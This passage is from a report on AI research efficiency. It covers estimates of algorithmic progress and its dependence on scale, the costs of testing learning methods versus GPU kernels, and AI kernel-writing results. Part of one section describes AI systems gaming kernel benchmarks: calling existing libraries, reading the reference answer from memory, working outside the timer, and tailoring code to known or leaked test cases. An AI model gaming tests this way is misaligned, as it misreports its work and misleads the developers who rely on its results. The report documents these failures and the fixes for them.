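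At Shanghai AI Laboratory, short evaluation jobs had the longest waits because the lab reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, so developers got late feedback on their models. Keeping more GPUs free would have brought results sooner but lowered utilization. The lab instead moved model loading and answer scoring out of the GPU jobs and balanced the work better across GPUs. These changes raised utilization and cut the time for a set of evaluations by a factor of up to 1.8.

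It is similarly unclear how much of the time spent on stopped jobs is wasted. Jobs that their users later stopped took 38% of Philly's GPU time, but a researcher who abandons a failing experiment halfway saves the GPU time that the second half would have used.

Automated researchers may lead labs to keep their chips busier. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any moment in August 2026, according to 吕's report. With that many, some agent nearly always has another experiment ready, and keeping an agent waiting for a chip costs much less than keeping a person waiting. But more agents don't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last, so a lab may still want to keep some chips free for such experiments.

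## How large have gains in learning per operation been, and do they depend on scale?

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. A newer estimate, which also covers later stages of training, is about sixfold a year. At least one of the largest gains depended on scale. In small experiments, transformers needed several times less compute than the networks they replaced, and in the large runs of 2023 they needed perhaps hundreds of times less.

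### How researchers estimate the gain

The direct method is to train the old design and the new one side by side and compare how many operations each needs to reach the same loss. Doing that for a decade of improvements is a lot of work, so the best-known estimates use published results from models of different ages. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law that includes the date to hundreds of language models. In simplified form it is

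loss = E + A × (C × g^t)^(−α)

where t is the number of years since the start of the data and g is the yearly gain. The fit put g at about 2.8, which means that the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months. A run in 2023 would then do as well as a run with 64 times the compute in 2019.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that this work implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They also cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true gain may be about a tenth of that. The developers with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two with a statistical fit.

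Loss is hard to compare across models that trained on different text, so newer estimates use benchmark scores. No single benchmark covers many years, because early models fail all the questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

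score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which would raise that score to 63% on a benchmark with s = 1.

With all the models on one scale, researchers can compare how much training compute the same capability took in different years. They found that it fell about sixfold per year, so a capability that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP one year would take about 10^25 the next. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, which is only roughly true. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

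One likely reason for the higher estimate is that benchmark scores include the effects of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. The later o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a clearly lower loss of 0.876. An estimate based on loss would therefore leave out almost all of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 and o3.

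The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. It measures how quickly the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls. That rate depends heavily on the starting point, and the data include Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with a great deal of compute. A developer that matches such a model with far fewer operations has made progress, but much of that progress is catching up with methods other labs already had.

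### What the counts include

All these estimates count operations, so they are affected by better training data but not by a faster kernel or a busier cluster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, "through better algorithms or data", and calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

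Better data may account for the larger part of these gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was far larger, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model.

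At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data increased learning per operation by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes increased it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

The gain from better data may be smaller for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

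Counting the operations in a training run can also understate the computation needed to produce a model. If a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the second model's count normally leaves out the operations used to generate that text.

### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released that year stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

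backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. According to a reply in the same discussion, the statement is about "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Anthropic also published its pretraining losses, which fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. They then stayed at 0.279 for two more models. In 2026 they fell quickly, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

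The compute multiplier implied by those losses depends on how much of the loss no training could remove. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, going from 0.279 to 0.237 is equivalent to using about 26 times as much compute if all the loss is reducible, and about 2,600 times as much if there is an irreducible loss of 0.15. Either figure would also include any increase in the number of operations used. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that methods have improved a great deal, but it doesn't give a yearly rate.

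### How a multiplier can grow with compute

A new method can lower the loss by the same proportion at every scale, or it can make the loss fall faster as compute grows. Suppose the reducible loss is A × C^(−a) with the old method and B × C^(−b) with the new one. A new-method run with C operations reaches a reducible loss of B × C^(−b). To match it, the old method needs a number of operations C_old such that

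A × C_old^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving for C_old gives (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a), and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If b equals a, the exponent on C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If b/a is 1.2, the multiplier grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, each time compute grows tenfold. Over five orders of magnitude of compute it grows tenfold, so a method with a multiplier of 2 at 10^20 FLOP has a multiplier of 20 at 10^25. If b is smaller than a, the advantage shrinks with scale and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

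This dependence on scale complicates any estimate of yearly progress. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With b/a at 1.2, that growth would raise the new method's multiplier by a third each year, even without new discoveries. A historical fit that includes only the date would count that increase as algorithmic progress.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing the individual improvements. They trained small transformers and removed or replaced one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network represents token order. Most of these components accounted for a gain of less than 1.5-fold, and none reached 2-fold.

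They also tested the improvements together, including the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, and it was the leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Some improvements evidently fix the same problem, so adding the second one helps less.

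For changes they couldn't easily test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies. These were gains of about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives a total of about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the answer was scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer without most of the later improvements, each in a range of sizes. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to each design:

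LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

retro transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Applying the multiplier formula to the LSTM and retro transformer curves gives a factor of about 14 for a transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP and about 1,400 for one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

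The size of the gain also depends on which design's compute budget is held fixed. A retro transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP using about 230 times less compute. The factor of 1,400 compares a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to the larger, hypothetical LSTM run needed to match it.

The second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divide their compute between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into a larger network. Google DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla found that the network and the text should grow about equally. According to the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a run of 10^24 FLOP would train a network of 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens under the older rule, and one of 41 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens under the newer rule.

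The two rules do about equally well at 10^19 FLOP, but the newer rule's advantage grows to a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. Later studies traced the older rule's error partly to the small size of the test runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years partly because the error made little difference until training runs became very large.

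Gundlach and colleagues split the 1,400-fold gain (1,309 by their own calculation) into two factors: 352 for moving from LSTMs to transformers that followed the 2020 rule, and 3.7 for switching to the corrected rule. Everything else they included, such as mixture-of-experts models, contributed a further factor of 2.6 at every scale. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate total progress at about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

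The table compares the estimates as yearly rates.

| Estimate | Period | Performance measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | loss | 1.3× |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | benchmarks | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with compute growing each year | 2012–2023 | loss | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | loss | 2.8× |
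| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | benchmarks | about 6× |
| MIRI, for catching up | 2023–2025 | benchmarks | 16–60× |

The lowest rates are for small, fixed amounts of compute, and the highest are for finished models, whose scores reflect reinforcement learning and whose developers could use more compute each year. The rates also cover different periods, so they may differ partly because progress sped up.

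The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays constant at a factor of 2. Developers stopped using LSTMs years ago, so a growing advantage over them doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the next model.

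### How far to trust the reconstruction

The total of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 figure is for a run about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 they set out to explain.

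The comparison may also underrate the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both designs in the same way, but they acknowledge that better settings at each size might improve the LSTM's exponent. On the other hand, their test inputs were only 128 tokens long. Transformers can refer directly to any earlier token, and this advantage would matter more on longer inputs.

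Other evidence supports the direction of the result, if not its exact size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale. It contrasts this with multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model generates text but brings no gain in training.

The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning transformed the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models need more compute to run, and the gain may grow with scale. The study also did not test any data improvements, and its factor of up to 3 for data is well below Patel and Han's 12. Using 12 would raise the small-scale total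 from 76 to about 300.

Mixture-of-experts models may also increase learning per operation by more than the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They took that figure from other studies and applied it at every scale, although developers can add experts as their budgets grow. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The true multiplier is below 18 because V3 would learn less than that dense model. But if the multiplier were 13 at 2023 scale instead of 2, mixture-of-experts models alone could account for nearly all of the missing factor of 6.5.

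All these objections concern the size of the total or each technique's share of it. Even if they are right, the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents still differ, and the 25% changes did not alter the finding that scale-dependent improvements made up most of the total. It is much less clear whether the improvements since 2023 depend on scale in the same way.

### GPT-2 for $73

A more concrete example is nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for about a six-hundredth of the original cost. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes offers a rough split of that saving:

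600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data)

Better methods and better data together contribute a factor of 40, which is only 1.7 times a year over about seven years. Patel and Han's figure of 44 is close. Like this one, it starts from GPT-2 and attributes more of the gain to data than to methods.

The split is a guess, and some of the factors overlap. For example, a better network design may also run faster on the same chip. The split is also for a very small run. At $3 an hour for an H100 and 40% MFU, $73 pays for about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest known gain that depends on scale. A run this small also could not show much of any newer gain that depends on scale.

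### What small experiments miss

Suppose a new method needs 25% more compute than the old one at 10^19 FLOP, a multiplier of 0.8. A researcher who tested it only at that scale would probably drop it, even though its multiplier at 10^25 FLOP would be almost 13 if b/a is 1.2. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better.

The opposite mistake is to adopt a method whose advantage shrinks with scale. A method with a multiplier of 1.5 at 10^19 FLOP and a b/a of 0.95 would have a multiplier of 0.75 at 10^25, so it would waste a quarter of the compute in a flagship run. Strict data filtering may behave this way, and some new optimizers do lose part of their advantage at larger scales.

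Running each method at several sizes helps, because the trend is more informative than any single result. The first method's multiplier would be only 0.32 at 10^17 FLOP, and its rise to 0.8 at 10^19 FLOP would be a good reason to keep testing. But small errors in the trend grow when it is extrapolated far. If the true b/a is 1.2 and the researcher estimates 1.25, the prediction for a run a million times larger will be too high by a factor of 2. Extending the tests to a hundredth of the final scale would reduce that error to about 26%, but for a flagship run of 10^25 FLOP, one test at that scale uses as much compute as 10,000 experiments at 10^19 FLOP.

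An automated researcher with a fixed stock of chips faces a milder form of this problem if the stock is large. It can still test methods at the scale of the lab's existing models, though not very often, but it loses the extra benefit that past methods gained as budgets grew. Davidson illustrates this loss with the invented company from earlier, whose 2026 methods had a multiplier of 3.3 over its 2025 methods in a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods only match what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the multiplier falls to 2.5.

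Davidson concludes that scale-dependence only slightly inflates the yearly gains AI companies measure, because a company compares its methods with last year's and its compute grows only a few-fold in a year. The inflation is much larger in the decade-long comparison with LSTMs, because compute grew by several orders of magnitude over that period. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains at the leading companies and guesses that they come from year-to-year comparisons like these. To check how much of such a gain would remain with fixed compute, a company would have to train a model with its newest methods at the previous year's scale and publish the result.

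## Why is a faster kernel cheaper to check than a better learning method?

A new kernel has to produce the same results as an existing program in less time, and testing that takes about two minutes on one GPU. Testing a new learning method means training models, usually many of them, to see whether they turn out better. Even with fairly small models, this can take 100,000 times as much GPU time. However, the kernel test is easier to cheat, and AI systems have often passed it without writing a useful kernel.

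### What a kernel test involves

The test program runs the new kernel and a trusted reference version on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Rounding normally causes small differences, so the program accepts any output within a set tolerance. Then it times the kernel over repeated runs. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, did three warm-up runs, took the median of ten timed runs, and repeated the whole measurement three times.

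Each run of a kernel is short. The simpler tasks in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* should take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100, so 100 runs should take at most 1.5 seconds. Compiling the kernel takes at least a minute, according to *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

Timing is also precise. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) ran the existing record program ten times on eight similar GPUs. The runs took 80.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A kernel that saved 1% of the time would stand out after one run of each version. The final loss also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.0014, which makes learning methods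 harder to compare.

### How many training runs a comparison takes

Two training runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses, because each starts from different random parameters and usually reads the text in a different order. The "seed" is the number that determines these random choices. To compare two methods, researchers train each with several seeds and compare the averages. The number of runs needed per method is about

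n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the methods are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the difference is as large as the noise, n is 15.7, so each method needs 16 runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

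*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning, where benchmark scores varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs 99 seeds per method.

Pretraining loss is less noisy. When djdumpling cut the speedrun's training schedule by 2%, the loss rose by 0.0037, or 2.6 times the noise between seeds. By the formula, three runs per method are enough to detect a learning gain worth 2% of the training steps, and about ten are enough for 1%. Noisier setups need more runs. The noise was 0.0036 in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) and 0.008 in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens. At 0.008, detecting the same difference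 in loss takes about 30 times as many runs as in the speedrun.

The new method's results can also vary more between seeds than the old one's. When *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) changed both the batch size and the depth of a small model, the standard deviation between seeds rose tenfold. Checking whether two improvements help or hinder each other takes still more runs, because researchers have to test four combinations (neither, each alone, and both together). The paper estimated that detecting an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would take 33 runs of each combination, or 132 in all.

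Small gains are easy to misread. djdumpling modified the attention layers and shortened training from 1,440 to 1,410 scheduled steps. The loss was 0.00076 lower than with the old program. The post reports a p-value of 0.0014 for that improvement, but the figure matches a test of whether the average loss is below the contest's target of 3.28. For the difference between the two programs, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.2, and detecting it reliably would take about 44 runs of each. When both programs used 1,410 steps, the new one's loss was 0.0045 lower, a difference that ten runs are enough to establish.

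Even a correct test sometimes finds a difference where none exists. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same program and found a significant difference. An automated researcher that tested 1,000 useless ideas with a two-sided test at the 5% level would find about 25 that seemed to help. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would require 48 runs per method instead of 16, so running new tests on the apparent winners usually takes less computation.

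The table compares the costs, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The last row also assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and H100s running at 40% MFU.

| Check | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compile, test and time one kernel | 0.03 | $0.10 |
| Two learning methods, 16 runs each, 124 million parameters | 5.7 | $17 |
| Two learning methods, 16 runs each, 1.2 billion parameters | 3,900 | $12,000 |

Contest rules require less testing for changes that only affect speed. A new *Modded-NanoGPT* speedrun record needs enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The rules waive this requirement for changes that only make the program run faster. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best very small model in ten minutes, has a similar exemption, according to its page *record submissions*.

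Researchers often skip repeat runs in larger experiments. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons that used a single run per method on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) repeated its runs at only one small setting because repeating them at every scale would have taken too much compute. Three seeds were enough at that setting because the smallest gain, 0.015, was large compared with the noise.

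### The cost of a fair baseline

More seeds don't help if the old method has poor settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Developers of newer optimizers had claimed that theirs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. But changing only AdamW's learning rate (the size of its steps) in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made it up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training just because its developers had tuned it and not AdamW.

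Using the same settings for both optimizers isn't fair either, because their best settings can differ. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion.

Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers separately for each of six combinations of model size and amount of text. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change did. AdamW has eight settings to tune. If each had five possible values, one pass would take 33 runs. If the other optimizers had as many settings, one pass for all 11 at all six combinations would take more than 2,000 runs.

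No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, measured by the tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The advantage shrank as models grew, from up to 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the advantage no longer improved benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15%, and Muon, one of the best new optimizers, 66.98%. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though Wen and colleagues did not train a model that large.

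A learning method may also need a good kernel before anyone can judge it fairly. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on measured time for language models because the standard Muon program spent more than half the training time on the optimizer step. Wen and colleagues say that good code can keep Muon's extra time below 10%.

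AI systems have taken some of the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues warn about. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents searched for better optimizers, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, and one agent stopped some runs too early. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents rejected some good ideas as a result.

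### Kernels that pass without being better

Kernel tests have the opposite problem, accepting kernels they should reject. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a Sakana AI system that wrote GPU kernels and checked them against a reference program. The paper reported speedups of 50 times or more for some operations. A later benchmarking paper by Lange and colleagues described loopholes in the benchmark that had produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times. A newer version of their system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, but only 1.49 times after they removed the flawed tasks.

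*KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways that generated programs have cheated. Some call an existing library instead of the new kernel. Others compute nothing and pass because the test reads the reference program's answer, which is still in memory. Others do their work where the timer doesn't measure it. Some tasks were also flawed because their correct outputs hardly depended on the input.

Many of these problems are easy to fix. The benchmark now offers more varied random inputs, and its designers have corrected tasks whose outputs barely changed and enlarged very short tasks, in which the time to launch a kernel had hidden the difference between good and bad ones. One task went from 0.013 to about 7 milliseconds. Another safeguard is to compare each kernel's measured speed with the chip's peak speed. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations, which require at least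 0.138 milliseconds on an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a kernel that seems faster must be skipping some of the work.

An incorrect kernel can also pass a test by accident. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes one that appeared to be 104 times as fast as the original but was reading meaningless values from memory. It was supposed to compute a softmax over 16,384 entries. The correct outputs average 0.00006, and the test accepted errors of up to 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros could have passed. Wafer noticed the problem because the speed was physically implausible. The company now runs each kernel several times on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ at all.

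AI systems can also tailor a kernel to the cases they know the benchmark will use. Gallego had three leading models repeatedly revise kernels, keeping each version that scored better. Of the 53 kernels that improved on the known cases, 16 failed to improve on a hidden case. Of those 16, one was about eight times as fast as the original on the known cases but 10% slower on the hidden one. Two gave wrong answers, and two others were sound but had no room to improve on the hidden case. Nobody told the models to cheat, but they were rewarded only for speed on the known cases, so they tuned the code for those alone.

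Some task descriptions revealed the hidden case, and the models then wrote special code for that too. They stopped when Gallego removed the information. He recommends keeping the hidden cases secret and choosing features that a program can't easily list in advance, such as the distribution of the data. He also recommends measuring both speed and correctness on the hidden cases.

A long training run uses the same matrix sizes millions of times, so a kernel tuned only for those sizes may be just what the developer needs. Its speedup is misleading if the developer expects it to carry over to other sizes. Testing ten more cases takes little compute, so even a much stricter kernel test uses far less than a training run.

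### Small errors that only training reveals

Kernel tests can also miss numerical errors that matter over a whole training run. Records 22 to 25 in the NanoGPT speedrun changed only how the program ran on the hardware, so their contributors didn't have to repeat the statistical test. A contestant later found that some of these programs reached an average loss of about 3.281, just above the target of 3.28. The organizer thinks he caused this by changing the constants used to convert numbers to 8 bits, a change he had expected to help slightly.

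That error was tiny, and the runs lasted three minutes. In longer runs, the damage can take much longer to show. Agrusa and colleagues could not reliably rank their 4-bit recipes even after 150 billion tokens. One run of that length with their 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $15,000 at the prices and speeds in the table. A kernel that uses coarser arithmetic has to pass the same expensive test as a learning method, but a kernel whose output matches the old one's bit for bit does not.

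### Cheaper tests for learning methods

Researchers can reduce the cost of testing a learning method with a scaling ladder, in which they train a series of increasingly large small-scale models and extrapolate the results to a large one. A ladder with runs at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the final compute costs 1.1% as much as the final run. For a flagship run of 10^25 FLOP, the ladder still costs about $230,000 per method, without repeated seeds or tuning, and the extrapolation can be wrong.

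A second way to save compute is to predict good settings for a large model from experiments on smaller ones. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best settings from 12 smaller experiments and used it to choose AdamW's settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the loss from a full search. If the reducible loss is 1 and the scaling exponent is 0.09 (illustrative values), a difference of 0.003 is equivalent to about 3% of the compute. That error is small if the method being tested doubles efficiency, but substantial if it improves efficiency by only 10%.

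Some methods make settings easier to transfer between model sizes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Hyperball in response to the shrinking gains. Hyperball fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update to it. Across small models of different widths and depths, the best learning rate changed by a factor of only 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary AdamW and Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was still 20–30% faster than the AdamW baseline, while ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster. The gains may therefore have shrunk partly because of how the optimizers controlled parameter size. Muon with Hyperball also beat AdamW by 0.04 in loss at 8 billion parameters, but both runs used settings chosen by hand, so this comparison is less reliable than those at smaller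 sizes.

The quickest shortcut is to judge a method by a short run or by the early part of a long one. Short runs can give very consistent results. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026), which used runs of two to ten minutes, the choice of settings affected results far more than the random seed did. But even consistent results may not hold for longer training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can flip during this phase. Hyperball starts slightly behind and pulls ahead as the learning rate falls, so a researcher who stopped the runs early would have rejected it. djdumpling had trouble with optimizers that average over tens of thousands of steps, because a run of 1,500 steps is too short for their benefits to appear.

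Short runs are therefore most useful for discarding clearly bad ideas. About a third of djdumpling's ideas failed after one run, and only the rest got eight runs. An automated researcher could give 100 ideas one speedrun each, for $53, and then run the best ten 16 times each, for $85. Training the best two and the old method at 1.2 billion parameters, with three learning rates each, would cost another $3,300. That last stage would take 96% of the money, and a flagship run of 10^25 FLOP would still be about 58,000 times larger than any run in that stage.

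## What have AI systems achieved in speeding up kernels and training code?

By August 2026, AI agents could write GPU kernels that matched or slightly beat expert-written ones in most direct comparisons, and on one newer operation their kernel was twice as fast as the official one. Eighteen months earlier, the best language models had beaten ordinary code on fewer than a fifth of the tasks in a standard test. The largest speedups, of 50 times or more, come from tests that start with very inefficient code. In the few cases where developers measured a whole system, a better kernel sped it up by less than 10%.

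### The tests of 2025

KernelBench, which Stanford Scaling Intelligence released in February 2025, tests whether a model can write faster versions of programs in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Of the 250 programs, 100 perform a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, 100 perform a short sequence of operations, and 50 are whole networks. The model succeeds on a task if its version gives the right outputs on five random inputs and runs faster than the original on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

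With one attempt per task, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 succeeded on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences and 2% of the whole networks, or just under 20% of all tasks. OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 16% of all tasks, and its older GPT-4o on less than 4%. The sequences were easier to speed up because PyTorch's default mode runs operations one at a time, so a model could gain speed by fusing them. For single operations, PyTorch already uses kernels that experts have tuned.

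Most failures were crashes or wrong outputs rather than slow code. These errors affected more than 70% of the programs from models without special reasoning training. One likely reason is that the models had seen few examples of CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, which made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code.

The models did much better with more attempts. DeepSeek's V3 succeeded on 4% of the sequences with one attempt and on 37% with 100 attempts. When models could use error messages and timing data to revise their programs, the success rates on the three groups of tasks rose to 43%, 72% and 18%, which is about half of all tasks overall. But V3 failed all 100 attempts on each of 34 variants of convolution.

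METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) tested how much AI models' kernel writing could improve with more effort. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, considers kernel writing a concrete bottleneck in AI development. It roughly estimates that optimized kernels save the world at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Before testing, METR removed 43 flawed KernelBench tasks, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. Some of these, such as averaging a softmax's outputs, had the same answer for every input.

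*AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of METR's study, says that METR spent about $20 per task, compared with less than $1 in the original KernelBench test, and gave the models programming manuals and a way to check their answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, made the kernels 1.81 times as fast on average. Taking the best kernel from any model on each task raised the average to 2.01. The original setup achieved 1.05, so the models' low scores there partly reflected low spending. The summary puts the break-even point at 27 H100-hours per workload, or about $80 of computing at $3 an hour.

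Most of these speedups were measured against code that nobody had tuned by hand. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported a gain on code that its own engineers had already optimized. Its AlphaEvolve system, which also found the 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the large matrix multiplications in Gemini, Google's main language model, into smaller ones. This made the affected kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

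### Giving agents better tools

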